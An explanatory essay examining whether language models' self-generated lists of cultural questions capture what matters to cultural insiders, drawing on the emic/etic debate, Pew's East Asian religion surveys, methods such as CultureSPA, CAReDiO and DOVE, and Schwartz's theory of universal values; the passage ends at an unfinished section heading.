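# Can an AI model's own list of cultural questions capture what matters to cultural insiders?

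## Insider and outsider categories, and why AI alignment depends on them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer people in nearly every country, and those people differ over things such as family, religion, manners and money. AI alignment is the work of making these systems behave as people want. Developers who try to align a model with many cultures need a description of each one, and a description starts from a list of topics. Someone chooses the topics, such as religion or gender roles, and writes questions under each. This list, with its boundaries between topics, is a taxonomy.

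A list of cultural questions that asks about religion can still miss common practices and beliefs. In 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 10,390 adults in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (Evans, Cooperman and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6% of Japanese adults called religion very important in their lives, compared with 42% of Americans in Pew's US surveys. Pew's *6 facts about religion and spirituality in East Asian societies* gives the share of Japanese adults who said they had no religion as 42%. Yet 74% of those with no religion had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year, and 59% had offered them food or drink. Half of all Japanese adults said that mountains, rivers or trees have spirits.

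The word "religion" explains much of the puzzle. Scholars brought the concept to East Asia only about a century ago, and people in Japan often take the usual translation, *shūkyō*, to mean an organised, hierarchical body such as a Christian church, not a practice such as cleaning the family grave. A woman in Osaka who cleans her parents' grave every year can truthfully answer that religion is unimportant to her, and a foreign reader can badly misunderstand her. Alan Cooperman, who directs Pew's research on religion, concedes in the John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life* that critics had a legitimate complaint about researchers who studied non-Western religion from Western perspectives. Pew kept a few of its standard questions but emphasised new ones about ancestors, spirits and deities. Its staff took advice from regional specialists and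 interviewed people in Japan and Taiwan about how they understood the wording, although they still drafted the questionnaire in English.

That kind of repair is slow and expensive, and developers now have the cheap alternative of letting a language model decide what to ask. Can a model's own list of cultural questions (a self-generated taxonomy) capture what matters to cultural insiders, people with sustained membership of the community? The questions can also come from researchers' theories, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten value types, from the insiders themselves, or from a combination of these sources.

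### Emic and etic

Anthropologists call the insider's way of looking at incense and graves "emic" and the outsider's "etic". The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in 1954 (Headland, 2004, *Kenneth Lee Pike*), taking them from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic". Pike had gone to live among Mixtec speakers in southern Mexico in 1935, sharing no language with them, and spent much of his career training others to analyse unwritten languages.

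Phonetics describes speech sounds by how the body makes them, using one inventory for all languages. Phonemics describes which differences between sounds matter to speakers of a particular language. To test whether a difference matters, linguists swap one sound for another in the same position and check whether native speakers hear a different word. English speakers hear "rip" and "lip" as different words, so /r/ and /l/ are separate phonemes in English. The two p's in "paper" also differ, since a puff of air follows only the first, but English speakers treat them as the same sound. In Hindi, that puff of air distinguishes one word from another, so a linguist who listened to Hindi with English categories would miss a distinction that Hindi speakers make.

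Pike wanted to treat all human behaviour this way. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) explains that an etic approach compares cultures using a general classification that the researcher devises in advance. An emic approach studies one culture at a time and looks for the distinctions that its members treat as significant, whether or not they are aware of doing so. Pike's example was two identical statements on the floor of a parliament, one meant to promote a bill and the other to obstruct it, which are the same act etically but different acts emically.

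When a pollster asks people in Japan the standard survey question about religion, "religion" is an etic category. It is also an imposed etic, the cross-cultural psychologist John Berry's term for a category that researchers take from one culture and apply to another without checking that it fits. Berry proposed a research sequence that corrects such categories by studying the culture from inside.

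### Pike against Harris

Pike's best-known opponent, the anthropologist Marvin Harris, accepted that there were two standpoints but disagreed with Pike about what to do with them. Pike treated etic categories as a starting point. A linguist in an unfamiliar village begins with a general chart of sounds and corrects it against what speakers treat as the same or different, until the description is wholly emic (in principle, Pike added, though probably never in practice). Harris, who traced customs to economic and ecological pressures, wanted etic description for its own sake. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, Harris (1976) wrote that the aim was to explain where the two accounts agree and where they differ, rather than to convert either into the other.

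Harris's study of calves in southern India shows why a researcher might want to use outsider categories. Farmers said that they fed and treated all their calves alike, but male calves died significantly more often. The farmers attributed this to males being weaker. Harris pointed out that Hindu belief forbade slaughter and that the farmers had no use for male draught animals. He concluded that they were culling the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. A researcher who recorded only the farmers' own categories would have had no category for culling.

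But Harris also gave a good example for the other side. In a small Brazilian town, he noticed children coming to school wearing one shoe. The natural inference was that children like going barefoot and that one shoe was a compromise. Watching alone could not have shown whether this was right, but when he asked the children and their parents, they said that two shoes were better and that brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money.

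These cases reflected a disagreement about the observer. Pike held that scholars are also shaped by their own surroundings, so their etic categories amount to the emic categories of a scientific community. Harris thought this would end any science of social life. He argued that scientists' categories earn a special standing by producing comparative theories that others can test. The two debated for four and a half hours before some 600 anthropologists at the American Anthropological Association's 1988 meeting in Phoenix, but did not resolve their disagreement. Mostowlansky and Rota describe the outcome as an inventory of contested issues, and anthropologists' interest in the emic-etic distinction as an analytical tool faded in the following decade.

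Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what a description is for. In a study of why male calves die, the farmers' account is one piece of evidence, and mortality figures can overrule it. The figures cannot overrule the farmers in the same way on what matters to them, because that is a fact about their own judgements. Harris came close to accepting this, since he held that the way to detect a mistaken emic rule is to check whether it fails to predict what informants will accept as appropriate. A list of cultural concerns is an attempt to find out what matters to people, so insiders should have the last word on whether it has succeeded, though not on why people in their culture behave as they do. Pike's suspicion of the observer also applies here, because the categories used by a questionnaire designer or a language model reflect the sources they were drawn from.

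### Why "emic" does not mean "whatever an insider says"

Researchers can't get an emic description just by asking an insider for a list, because insiders often can't state the rules they follow. English speakers treat the two p's of "paper" as the same sound without being able to state any rule about puffs of air. Much social knowledge is like this. A person may see at once that a gift is wrong for the occasion but be unable to say what principle it breaks. The analyst has to draw out such rules by asking about contrasts, such as whether two things count as the same and whether something would be proper in a particular situation.

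Insiders can also speak in outsiders' categories. Harris gives an example from the anthropologist Roger Sanjek's work on personal networks. Asking informants to name the people who are significant to them gives an emic result, because the informants apply their own filter. If the researcher instead asks the same informants to recall everyone they dealt with, significant or not, the result is etic. Pew's 6% is etic in this sense, because insiders were answering an outsider's question. Interviewing ten times as many Japanese adults would make the figure more precise but would not change what it measures.

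Outsiders can write emic descriptions. Two anthropologists, John Fischer and Ward Goodenough, classified the same kind of household on the Pacific island of Truk, in which a married man lived with his father, who was living with his own mother-in-law. Fischer recorded residence with the father. Goodenough recorded residence with the mother's brother, even though that uncle lived elsewhere, because he reasoned that the islanders traditionally traced descent through women and could not be following any other principle. Goodenough's account was the emic one, but it was not clearly better, because the islanders' living arrangements were already changing and an account based on their traditional principles could miss the change.

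For reasons like these, Sutcliffe, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, considers emic and etic a stronger research tool than "insider" and "outsider". The terms classify a description by how it was built, whoever built it. It is also often hard to decide who is an insider. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of Japanese adults who were raised as Buddhists but now identify as something else still felt a personal connection to the Buddhist way of life. A researcher recruiting Buddhist insiders could reasonably include or exclude these people, and would get somewhat different lists depending on the choice.

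### How a list of topics reaches a model

A taxonomy influences a model's behaviour through several stages. Someone picks the topics, and a person or a language model writes questions under each one. People from the culture answer the questions, or a model answers on their behalf. Developers then either train their model to give similar answers or score it by how closely its answers match.

AI researchers often take their topics from existing surveys. Social scientists have run the World Values Survey (WVS) in waves since 1981, putting a largely common questionnaire on subjects such as family, work, politics, religion and morality to national samples in dozens of countries. AI researchers widely use it to test and train models on culture because its answers can be compared across countries. Their results then depend on choices that the survey's designers made for their own purposes, usually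 long before anyone considered evaluating chatbots.

A mistake in drawing up the list is very hard to detect from the final scores. If the list has no entry for ancestors, nobody writes or answers a question about them, and a model that would fail any question about household altars can still get full marks. Better translation and larger samples improve the answers to the listed questions, but they don't add the missing ones.

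The makers of a list can go wrong in three ways, each with a different remedy. The most obvious is omission, where the list leaves out something insiders care about. Evans and colleagues note that standard questions about belief in god come from monotheistic religions and may miss key elements of spiritual life in East Asia. In Japan's Shinto tradition, for example, *kami* are spirits or deities that inhabit the land and forces of nature such as the wind. People can't report a belief like that on a questionnaire that asks only about god, so Pew wrote separate questions about spirits in the landscape, in buildings and in physical objects.

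A subtler fault is wrong weight, where the list includes a concern but gives it too many or too few questions. In Japan, 38% of adults said that religion was at least somewhat important to them, while 71% said that it would be important to follow traditional rites at a family member's funeral. A developer who used the first figure to divide a hundred questions among topics, and put funerals under religion, would include few questions about religion and even fewer about funerals.

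A boundary between categories is wrong if insiders would not draw it there. Pew asked people whether they agreed with each of several descriptions of Buddhism. Of Japanese Buddhists, 78% agreed that it is a culture one is part of, and 47% that it is a religion one chooses to follow. A taxonomy with separate headings for "religion" and "culture" has to put Buddhism under one of them, and many of these respondents would find either choice odd. Boundaries can also change headline numbers substantially. Vietnam's 2019 census counted 5% of the population as Buddhist, while Pew's survey found 38% of adults. The census reportedly counts only people who have formally registered with the state-recognised Buddhist body.

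Drawing a category's boundary in the wrong place can distort how important the topic seems. If "religion" means only churches and sects, for example, it leaves out ancestors, and religion then seems unimportant to most people in Japan. Anyone who finds that a topic seems to matter surprisingly little in a culture should check the boundary before concluding that its members do not care about it.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

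Developers commonly align a model by collecting many people's judgements of its answers and training it towards the answers that do best overall. This tends to produce one averaged set of values. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three things it could mean.

One approach is for a model to show the range of reasonable answers. This is called Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the set of policies that a public will consider. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. Such a model, asked whether a family should hold a traditional funeral for a father who had no religion, would present several defensible views in a single reply without choosing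 one.

Steerable pluralism means that a user or developer can direct the model to adopt a given outlook and get answers that faithfully reflect it. A model asked to answer as a Vietnamese Catholic might should not answer as a generic Catholic, because Christian practice differs between countries. In Pew surveys, 86% of Vietnamese Christians said they had burned incense for their ancestors in the past year, compared with 24% of Christians in South Korea.

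Distributional pluralism means that a model, asked the same question many times, gives each answer about as often as the members of some population do. For Pew's question on the importance of religion, the target for Japan would be 6% "very", 32% "somewhat", 38% "not very" and 23% "not at all". A model could match all four numbers without having learned anything about the 79% of Japanese adults who burned incense for their ancestors that year.

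## The case for letting the model write the questions

The best argument for letting a model write the list of cultural questions is that it has learned from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for others in their own culture. Someone complaining online about a cousin's wedding uses their own categories, not a researcher's. A model trained on such writing might avoid the problem Pew had with its standard question in Japan, because people write about graves, funerals and family duties whether or not they think of them as religion.

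Some evidence suggests that developers can get this material back out. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that simply telling Meta's Llama 3 to answer as a person from a given country effectively brought its survey answers closer to that country's. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) compared the survey answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with those of real Egyptians. The match was better in Arabic than in English (50.2 against 47.1 on a hundred-point scale that gives partial credit for near misses). Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, did worse in Arabic. Both results make sense if the Arabic text contains Egyptian views that the English text lacks.

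A model can also cheaply produce thousands of candidate questions without any fieldwork, including for a minority that no national survey samples properly. Surveys cover fewer groups, and even the World Values Survey covered only 57 countries in its seventh wave.

But communities without good surveys often have little text online too. Cohere (2026), an AI developer, challenges the common assumption that a trained model already has cultural knowledge that only needs drawing out, and suggests that the gaps may start in the training data. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models matched the answers of better-off respondents more closely than those of people with less education and lower social class. So a model's list is likely to be worst for some of the groups that surveys miss.

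### CultureSPA, step by step

Xu and colleagues built a method called CultureSPA to see how far a model could get with questions and answers it wrote itself. It starts from 260 multiple-choice questions in the World Values Survey on 13 topics: social values and stereotypes, happiness, trust and membership of organisations, economic values, corruption, migration, security, postmaterialism (roughly, whether people value having a say more than growth and order), science and technology, religious values, ethical norms, political participation, and political regimes.

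Xu and colleagues generated each question by telling the model that it was a social scientist on the World Values Survey team and giving it one of the topics. The prompt included five example questions on that topic, three from the survey and two that the model had written earlier. The new question had to stay on the topic but differ clearly from the examples. They repeated this until they had 1,000 questions per topic, then threw out 153 of the 13,000, mostly for badly formed answer options or duplication. One of the remaining questions asks whether people have a moral obligation to reduce their carbon footprint. Another, under religious values, asks whether people facing a moral dilemma rely on their own moral compass, on religious teachings or on their community's beliefs.

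The model then answers every question nineteen times. One prompt describes it only as a real person with a set of values, and the other eighteen describe it as a real person with a particular background, such as Kenyan or Thai. A question enters the training data for Kenya only if the Kenyan answer differs from the answer with no country attached. About 62,000 of the roughly 231,000 combinations of question and country (27%) passed this filter.

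The last step is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the surviving questions and their culture-specific answers. A single model trained on all eighteen countries' data did slightly better than separate models for each country.

Xu and colleagues scored the results against the World Values Survey's human respondents. For a given country, let *a* be the most common human answer to a question and *r* the model's answer, both as option numbers. Over *N* questions the score is

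$$S = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right) \times 100$$

where *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance possible. Suppose there were only two questions, each with four options, and the country's usual answers were 1 and 2. A model that answered 1 and 4 would be at a distance of 2. The largest distance, with both answers off by the full length of the scale, is about 4.24, so the score would be 53. A score of 70 therefore does not mean that the model got 70% of the questions right.

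The formula reduces each country to its most common answer, so the range of Japanese opinion that Pew found on the importance of religion would become "not very". It also gives more weight to questions with longer scales, because it squares raw option numbers. The survey asks how important God is on a ten-point scale and how important family is on a four-point one, so the largest possible error about God adds nine times as much to the sum as the largest possible error about family.

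These are the scores for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, when the test prompt names the country. For the last column, the researchers also used "cross-culture thinking" to produce the training answers, prompting the model to consider three similar cultures and three different ones before answering.

| Country | Prompt only | CultureSPA | CultureSPA with cross-culture thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.31 | 72.54 | 71.51 |
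| Canada | 73.15 | 75.22 | 74.15 |
| Bolivia | 60.42 | 62.78 | 64.29 |
| Brazil | 60.67 | 62.15 | 61.63 |
| Britain | 70.29 | 71.24 | 71.46 |
| Netherlands | 70.07 | 72.38 | 73.84 |
| Germany | 69.91 | 69.08 | 69.42 |
| Ukraine | 67.84 | 68.45 | 70.23 |
| China | 65.51 | 65.10 | 67.43 |
| Russia | 66.51 | 67.82 | 68.03 |
| India | 63.14 | 63.92 | 64.01 |
| Thailand | 67.08 | 67.74 | 69.21 |
| Kenya | 60.09 | 62.73 | 63.15 |
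| Nigeria | 60.46 | 62.81 | 65.42 |
| Ethiopia | 61.92 | 60.47 | 64.44 |
| Zimbabwe | 63.65 | 64.01 | 64.42 |
| Australia | 69.47 | 71.44 | 69.46 |
| New Zealand | 71.39 | 71.25 | 72.09 |
| **Average** | **66.22** | **67.29** | **68.01** |

The average gain is one or two points, small beside the initial 13-point gap between Canada and Kenya. Plain CultureSPA raised the scores of fourteen countries and lowered those of Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Xu and colleagues report steadier gains for underrepresented cultures, particularly African ones. Their claim holds for cross-culture thinking, which gave the four African countries 2.8 points on average. But plain CultureSPA gave them about one point, and the United States and Canada about two.

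It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the model's own questions. Putting the cross-culture instructions in the test prompt, without fine-tuning, gave an average of 67.50, slightly above plain CultureSPA. The highest average in the study, 69.11, also required showing the model five real survey answers from the target country alongside each question.

### What the scores leave untested

CultureSPA lets the model write questions but not choose topics. Every generated question has to fit one of the survey's 13 headings, so researchers still impose the taxonomy, and a model that had learned a great deal about household altars could only write about them under "religious values". Xu and colleagues cut the seeds from 260 questions to one per topic, and the average barely moved (67.28 against 67.29), so thirteen real questions seem to be enough. But they kept the same thirteen topics and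 did not let the model pick its own, which would have directly tested a self-generated taxonomy.

The scoring has the same limit because it also uses the World Values Survey, so the model gets no credit for anything it learned outside the survey's subjects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at questions from this survey. They also checked the generated questions for formatting but did not ask people from the eighteen countries whether the questions were worth asking.

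The filter causes a less obvious problem. To illustrate with Japan, which was not one of the eighteen countries, suppose the model writes the question "How often should a family make offerings to relatives who have died?", with options from "never" to "several times a year", and most people in Japan would choose "several times a year".

If the model answers "never" with no country in the prompt and "several times a year" when answering as a Japanese person, the filter keeps the question, and training on it teaches the model something true. If the model has instead learned the common claim that Japan is not religious and answers "never" both times, the filter drops the question. The training data will then contain nothing that could correct the model's mistake, even though Japan does differ from the model's default answer here.

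The filter can also keep a wrong answer. If a model's answer changes from "once a year" by default to "never" for Japan, the question goes into the training data with that false answer. Aliah Zewail, a reviewer at the University of Massachusetts, raised this objection in an open peer review (2024), asking how the researchers could know that a change was correct.

The filter can also remove a correct answer because it is too widely shared. If the model answers "several times a year" with and without Japan in the prompt, the filter discards the question, however much offerings matter to Japanese families. It selects for difference from the model's default, but people often care most about things that people elsewhere care about too.

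Xu and colleagues have some evidence that the filter helps. When they trained the model on an equal number of examples in which the answer had *not* shifted, results improved for a few countries that the model already matched well, such as Canada and Britain, but worsened for countries in Asia and Africa. A random sample worked better, and the shifted examples worked best. So shifted answers are better training material on the whole, at least on subjects that the survey covers. The experiment didn't test subjects outside the survey, such as offerings to the dead.

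A stronger model would probably recognise more differences between cultures and lose fewer questions this way, but it would still work under the same thirteen headings.

### Systems with a freer hand

Later systems depend less on the survey, though they get their categories from different places. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdAEM* that existing tests of models' values are so dated or generic that different models give much the same answers. Their system automatically writes new test questions, and keeps extending them, to find ones that models answer differently. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but insiders have no say in what counts as a good question. If every model gave the same wrong answer about Ethiopian mourning, the question would not help distinguish the models, although Ethiopians might consider it one of the most important to ask.

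*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on the emic-etic distinction. It defines the emic view as the beliefs that members widely share and treat as central, and the etic view as the traits that set a culture apart from others. (Pike used the words differently. In his sense, a description of a widely shared belief is still etic if it uses an outsider's categories.) The system starts with questions on what the paper calls core cultural aspects, then alternately rewrites the questions and answers until the pairs score well on both criteria.

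To measure what is central to a culture, Yao and colleagues borrow from cultural consensus theory, which looks for agreement among people who know the culture well. In their system, however, language models play the part of those people. Each simulated rater scores an answer by

$$\log p(\text{culture} \mid \text{question, answer}) - \log p(\text{culture} \mid \text{question})$$

which is the amount by which the answer strengthens the model's association with the culture. If the model puts the probability of Japan at 20% from the question alone and at 80% after seeing the answer, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. The system averages this over the raters. A second measure favours answers that are unlike the ones the model writes for other cultures.

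A stereotype can do well on the first measure simply because it is recognisable. The consensus is also weaker evidence than it would be among people. When ten villagers agree about a custom, their agreement is evidence because they could have disagreed. In these experiments, the model that the researchers were trying to align also played all the raters, so a mistake it makes in one role is likely to turn up in the others.

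CAReDiO seems to be an efficient way of choosing training data. Yao and colleagues report that as few as 200 examples produced better results on cultural benchmarks than larger datasets, including some compiled by hand. Their conference slides (2026) give an example of the kind of question they want: what does a man need to give a woman when getting married? One answer lists a betrothal gift and the wedding expenses, while another has the couple merging their finances as equals. The question separates cultures well, but it would be an odd first question in a community where the bride's family pays.

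Of these systems, DOVE comes closest to using insiders' own categories. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 15,000 essays, articles and blog posts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, on 824 topics. DOVE's categories come from these documents rather than from a theory of values. A language model extracts expressions of value and groups them into "codes", which together form a codebook. The system splits codes that it uses often but that capture their documents poorly, and merges rarely used codes into their nearest neighbours. This is meant to keep the codebook as small as possible while preserving the values in the text.

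There is some evidence that categories found this way pick up things a survey misses. Lee and colleagues compared twelve models' scores on DOVE and the World Values Survey with how well those models detected culturally harmful content. The correlation was 0.32 for DOVE and 0.16 for the survey. When they removed the codebook and compared the documents directly, DOVE's correlation fell to 0.05. They also criticise the survey's multiple-choice format as sensitive to how the options are framed.

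Even so, the codebook is not purely the work of insiders, because GPT-4o and two other models wrote some of the documents behind it. The system also merges codes by frequency and similarity of wording, which may not match the distinctions that members of a culture would make. For example, it replaced "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" with "Filial Devotion". A reader in Seoul might be happy with that, or might say that piety involves duties to one's parents that respect does not.

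Lee and colleagues had four people with psychology backgrounds check a sample of 50 documents and 100 codes for fit, meaning and conciseness, and the four agreed reasonably well (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This kind of check can catch a value that appears in the documents and is missing from the codebook, but not a concern that people rarely write about. Training in psychology also doesn't make someone a cultural insider. People can also screen questions one at a time, as in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), which requires each question to rate well on importance, distinctiveness and plausibility.

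### Is a model's standpoint emic or etic?

Developers could also just ask the model to take an insider's view. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried something similar, which they call anthropological prompting. They tell the model that there are in-group and out-group ways of thinking about a question, and add short notes on matters such as kinship, class, personal experience and cultural relativism. They then describe a person, such as a married man of 46 from Fayoum in Egypt who considers himself lower middle class, and ask the model to reason in a paragraph before choosing that person's answer to a survey question.

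With this prompt, GPT-3.5 matched the real Egyptian respondent exactly 28% of the time, up from 24% with a plain description of the person. The score with partial credit rose from 48 to 51, and results became more even across social classes and levels of education. But the plain prompt required the model to answer without commentary, so the improvement may come from the chance to reason rather than from emic perspectives. Both prompts also gave the model the goal of convincing readers that the answer came from the person described. An answer can convince readers, particularly if they are not Egyptian, without being the one that person would give.

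By default, models tend to write about most cultures from an outsider's perspective. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries, and used another model to judge whether the reporter sounded like an insider. The reporter's lines are questions about culture, so the results bear directly on question-writing. For the United States, the reporter sounded like an insider in more than 88% of scripts on average. For Papua New Guinea, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 73% to 94% of scripts, depending on the model.

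The scripts differed in content as well as tone. Distinctive words in the American scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those for China included "piety", "lantern" and "lunar", and those for Papua New Guinea included "tribes" and "ceremonial". A list of questions for Chinese people in this vein would focus heavily on festivals and might leave out jobs or the cost of a flat. When Wan and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own scripts, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by about 61% on average. That is a large change in how the reporter comes across, but a reporter can sound like an insider and still ask about the wrong things.

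*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, used ordinary questions instead of interviews. It gathered 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit forums connected with seven countries, including India and Turkey, and had three small open models reply without assigning them a cultural role. A judge model then labelled each reply as an insider's or an outsider's. All three models mostly replied as outsiders, although Ministral, from the French company Mistral, sounded like an insider about 11 percentage points more often than the other two. Two people checked a sample of the labels. Both almost always agreed with the "outsider" labels, but one agreed with every "insider" label and the other with only three in four.

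The insider replies were also more likely to be emotional, validating and empathetic. Pawar and colleagues warn that this link may partly reflect their method, since the same model judged both stance and tone, and a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count towards each. If so, the judge may have labelled some replies "insider" because they were warm. Its instructions were to assess stance and ignore whether the content was correct, so even a correct "insider" label does not show that the model that wrote the reply had identified what mattered to the person asking.

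*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that we should think of a model as having a particular standpoint, rather than as a neutral instrument with some bias to remove. This evidence suggests that the standpoint is mixed. Much of the material a model learns from is emic, because insiders wrote it for each other. But the questions it writes are mostly etic, because they follow a survey's headings, focus on what makes one country look different from another, or start from an American point of view.

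Better prompts and better training text may well improve a model's list, but they would not be enough to make it emic. Pike's test for sounds needed native speakers, and insiders are likewise needed to decide whether filial respect and filial piety are different values, or whether offerings to the dead belong under religion. A model can suggest answers, and some will be right, but someone has to ask insiders to find out which.

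## The case for one list of values for all cultures

CultureSPA took its headings from the World Values Survey. Shalom Schwartz wanted a firmer basis than a survey's topics, so he asked what goals people need in order to live together, and arrived at ten kinds of value that he thought every culture would recognise. If he was right, developers could ask everyone about the same ten kinds of value and compare the answers, without needing a new list for each country.

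A theory also gives the author of a list a reason to stop adding values. Schwartz built on the work of Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist who had compiled a survey of 36 values. Rokeach cut these from a much longer collection, drawn from earlier writing, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. He hoped that the 36 were reasonably comprehensive but conceded that he could not yet claim they were.

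### Ten values from three requirements

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in life. Security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. He argues that every person and society has to cope with individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and what groups need to function and survive. People turn these requirements into goals they can name and discuss. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group.

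| Value type | Central goal | Examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Coordination, group |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Coordination, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life | Biological |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | A varied life | Biological |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Biological, coordination |
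| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | Biological, group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Helpful, forgiving | All three |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Devout, humble | Group |
| Conformity | Restraint of what would upset others or break norms | Obedient, polite | Coordination, group |
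| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Social order | All three |

The three requirements are so broad that someone else could plausibly derive eight or fourteen types from them instead of ten. Schwartz also drew on earlier theories, questionnaires from several cultures, and religious and philosophical writing. And he thinks universalism emerges only once people have met outsiders, seen that their groups depend on one another and noticed that natural resources are scarce. So the derivation makes the ten types reasonable candidates, but the case for them rests mainly on how well they fit real respondents' answers.

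The types are at least broad enough to avoid some of the mistakes of a narrower list. They cover the woman in Osaka who tends her parents' grave but calls religion unimportant, because tradition includes a culture's customs as well as a religion's. Schwartz reports that he could sort nearly every item from existing lists, including the Chinese Value Survey, into one of the ten types.

### A circle of compatible and conflicting goals

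Schwartz also proposed that the ten types form a circle. Starting at self-direction, the order is universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. People can pursue neighbouring values together. Power and achievement, for example, are both about social superiority. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Someone focused on personal success will often neglect people who need help, so achievement sits opposite benevolence.

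Two broad oppositions summarise the circle. One sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other sets self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

The circle lets researchers predict how the whole set of values will relate to another variable. Schwartz describes a study of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel that measured their readiness for social contact with Arabs. He expected readiness to have its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with tradition, with correlations declining in both directions around the circle from universalism. The correlations ran from 0.40 for universalism to −0.41 for tradition, in almost exactly the predicted order. The ten types therefore seem to reflect something real about people, although questionnaire profiles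 are a weaker guide to judgements about concrete cases.

### How the theory could fail

Schwartz's main test used a survey of 56 values, each with a short explanation. Respondents rated each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). For each sample, a computer then mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. For example, "an exciting life" and "a varied life" usually land near each other.

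Schwartz had assigned each value to a type beforehand, so he could check whether the values of each type formed their own region on the map. He generally required at least 70% of the values in a region to be ones he had judged capable of expressing the region's type. The map shows which values go together in people's minds, but not which ones matter most to them.

The theory could fail this test if values of one type were scattered across the map or if opposed types appeared side by side. It could also fail if a value appeared in a region that didn't fit its meaning, or if a group of values formed a region that the theory didn't include. At least two judges checked each map for regions that nobody had predicted.

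The 1994 results came from 97 samples in 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents. All ten types had separate regions in 29% of samples, and in another 39% eight did and the other two were mixed together. In 84% of samples, every type either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour, as expected if the types form a circle of related goals. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. The full order of the ten types fitted somewhat less well in the Far East and South America than in Europe and other Western countries.

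This is strong evidence that the ten types are widely recognisable. But it doesn't show that they are complete, because a study based on 56 values can't detect a value that isn't among them. For example, in an earlier study, *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), social power emerged as a distinct type only in Hong Kong, the only place where the researchers had studied it.

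### What local researchers added

To guard against this, Schwartz encouraged his collaborators to add values from their cultures that his survey lacked. Researchers in ten of the 44 countries added as many as ten values, and he drew new maps for the 19 samples with added values.

Almost every value they added fell into a region that matched its meaning. Chastity fell in tradition, for example, and "clever" in achievement. The one partial exception was in Poland, where four values about good citizenship formed their own region between security and conformity among schoolteachers. Among Polish students, the same four values fell inside security. None of the additions changed the overall structure. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, reports a similar check with values added in 18 countries. He and his colleagues assigned each new value to one of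 the ten types in advance, and the new values correlated with the core values of those types as expected.

Schwartz also checked whether his list was missing any major kind of motivation. When he deleted all the values in one of the four broad groups, such as openness to change, an empty area appeared on the map where they had been. The maps with all the values included had no large empty areas, so he inferred that no major kind was missing.

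Neither test counted against the theory, though either could have. But the tests are better at catching some omissions than others. Schwartz divided each map completely into segments, so a single new value had to land in one of them. It could land in the wrong segment, but only several related values could form a new region. If a researcher added just one value of a truly new kind, it would probably have been grouped with its nearest neighbours. The search for holes has a similar weakness. Deleting a whole broad group of values shows that the method can detect a very large gap, but it might miss a small one, and a concern that did not belong on the circle at all would leave no hole.

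Who was asked also matters. The people adding values were academics who had the 56-item survey in front of them, and they could add only general goals such as "chastity", not specific practices such as "cleaning the family grave". Of the 97 samples, 83 consisted of schoolteachers or university students.

Schwartz wrote that the question of whether the ten types are exhaustive "cannot be answered definitively", and noted that his evidence came only from contemporary literate cultures.

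### The unsettled place of spirituality

Schwartz considered spirituality as a possible eleventh type from the start. Values such as a spiritual life, inner harmony and meaning in life share the goal of finding meaning, and they fit his definition of a value. But he doubted that this goal followed from the three universal requirements, so he included extra values in the survey to see whether a spirituality region would appear.

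Spirituality appeared in only 42% of samples, even after he relaxed the rule to require three of five relevant values. He concluded that it was not a reliable type across cultures and left it out. Conformity, by comparison, had its own region in 60% of samples, and in all samples once he counted regions shared with its neighbours.

Leaving spirituality out is sensible if the aim is a list that works everywhere. But in 42% of samples, people who cared about one spiritual value tended to care about the others, so a developer aligning a model with one of those communities would want spirituality as a category. Schwartz's criterion excludes a concern because some cultures organise it differently, but pluralistic alignment is supposed to respect those differences.

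### When a listed value means something else

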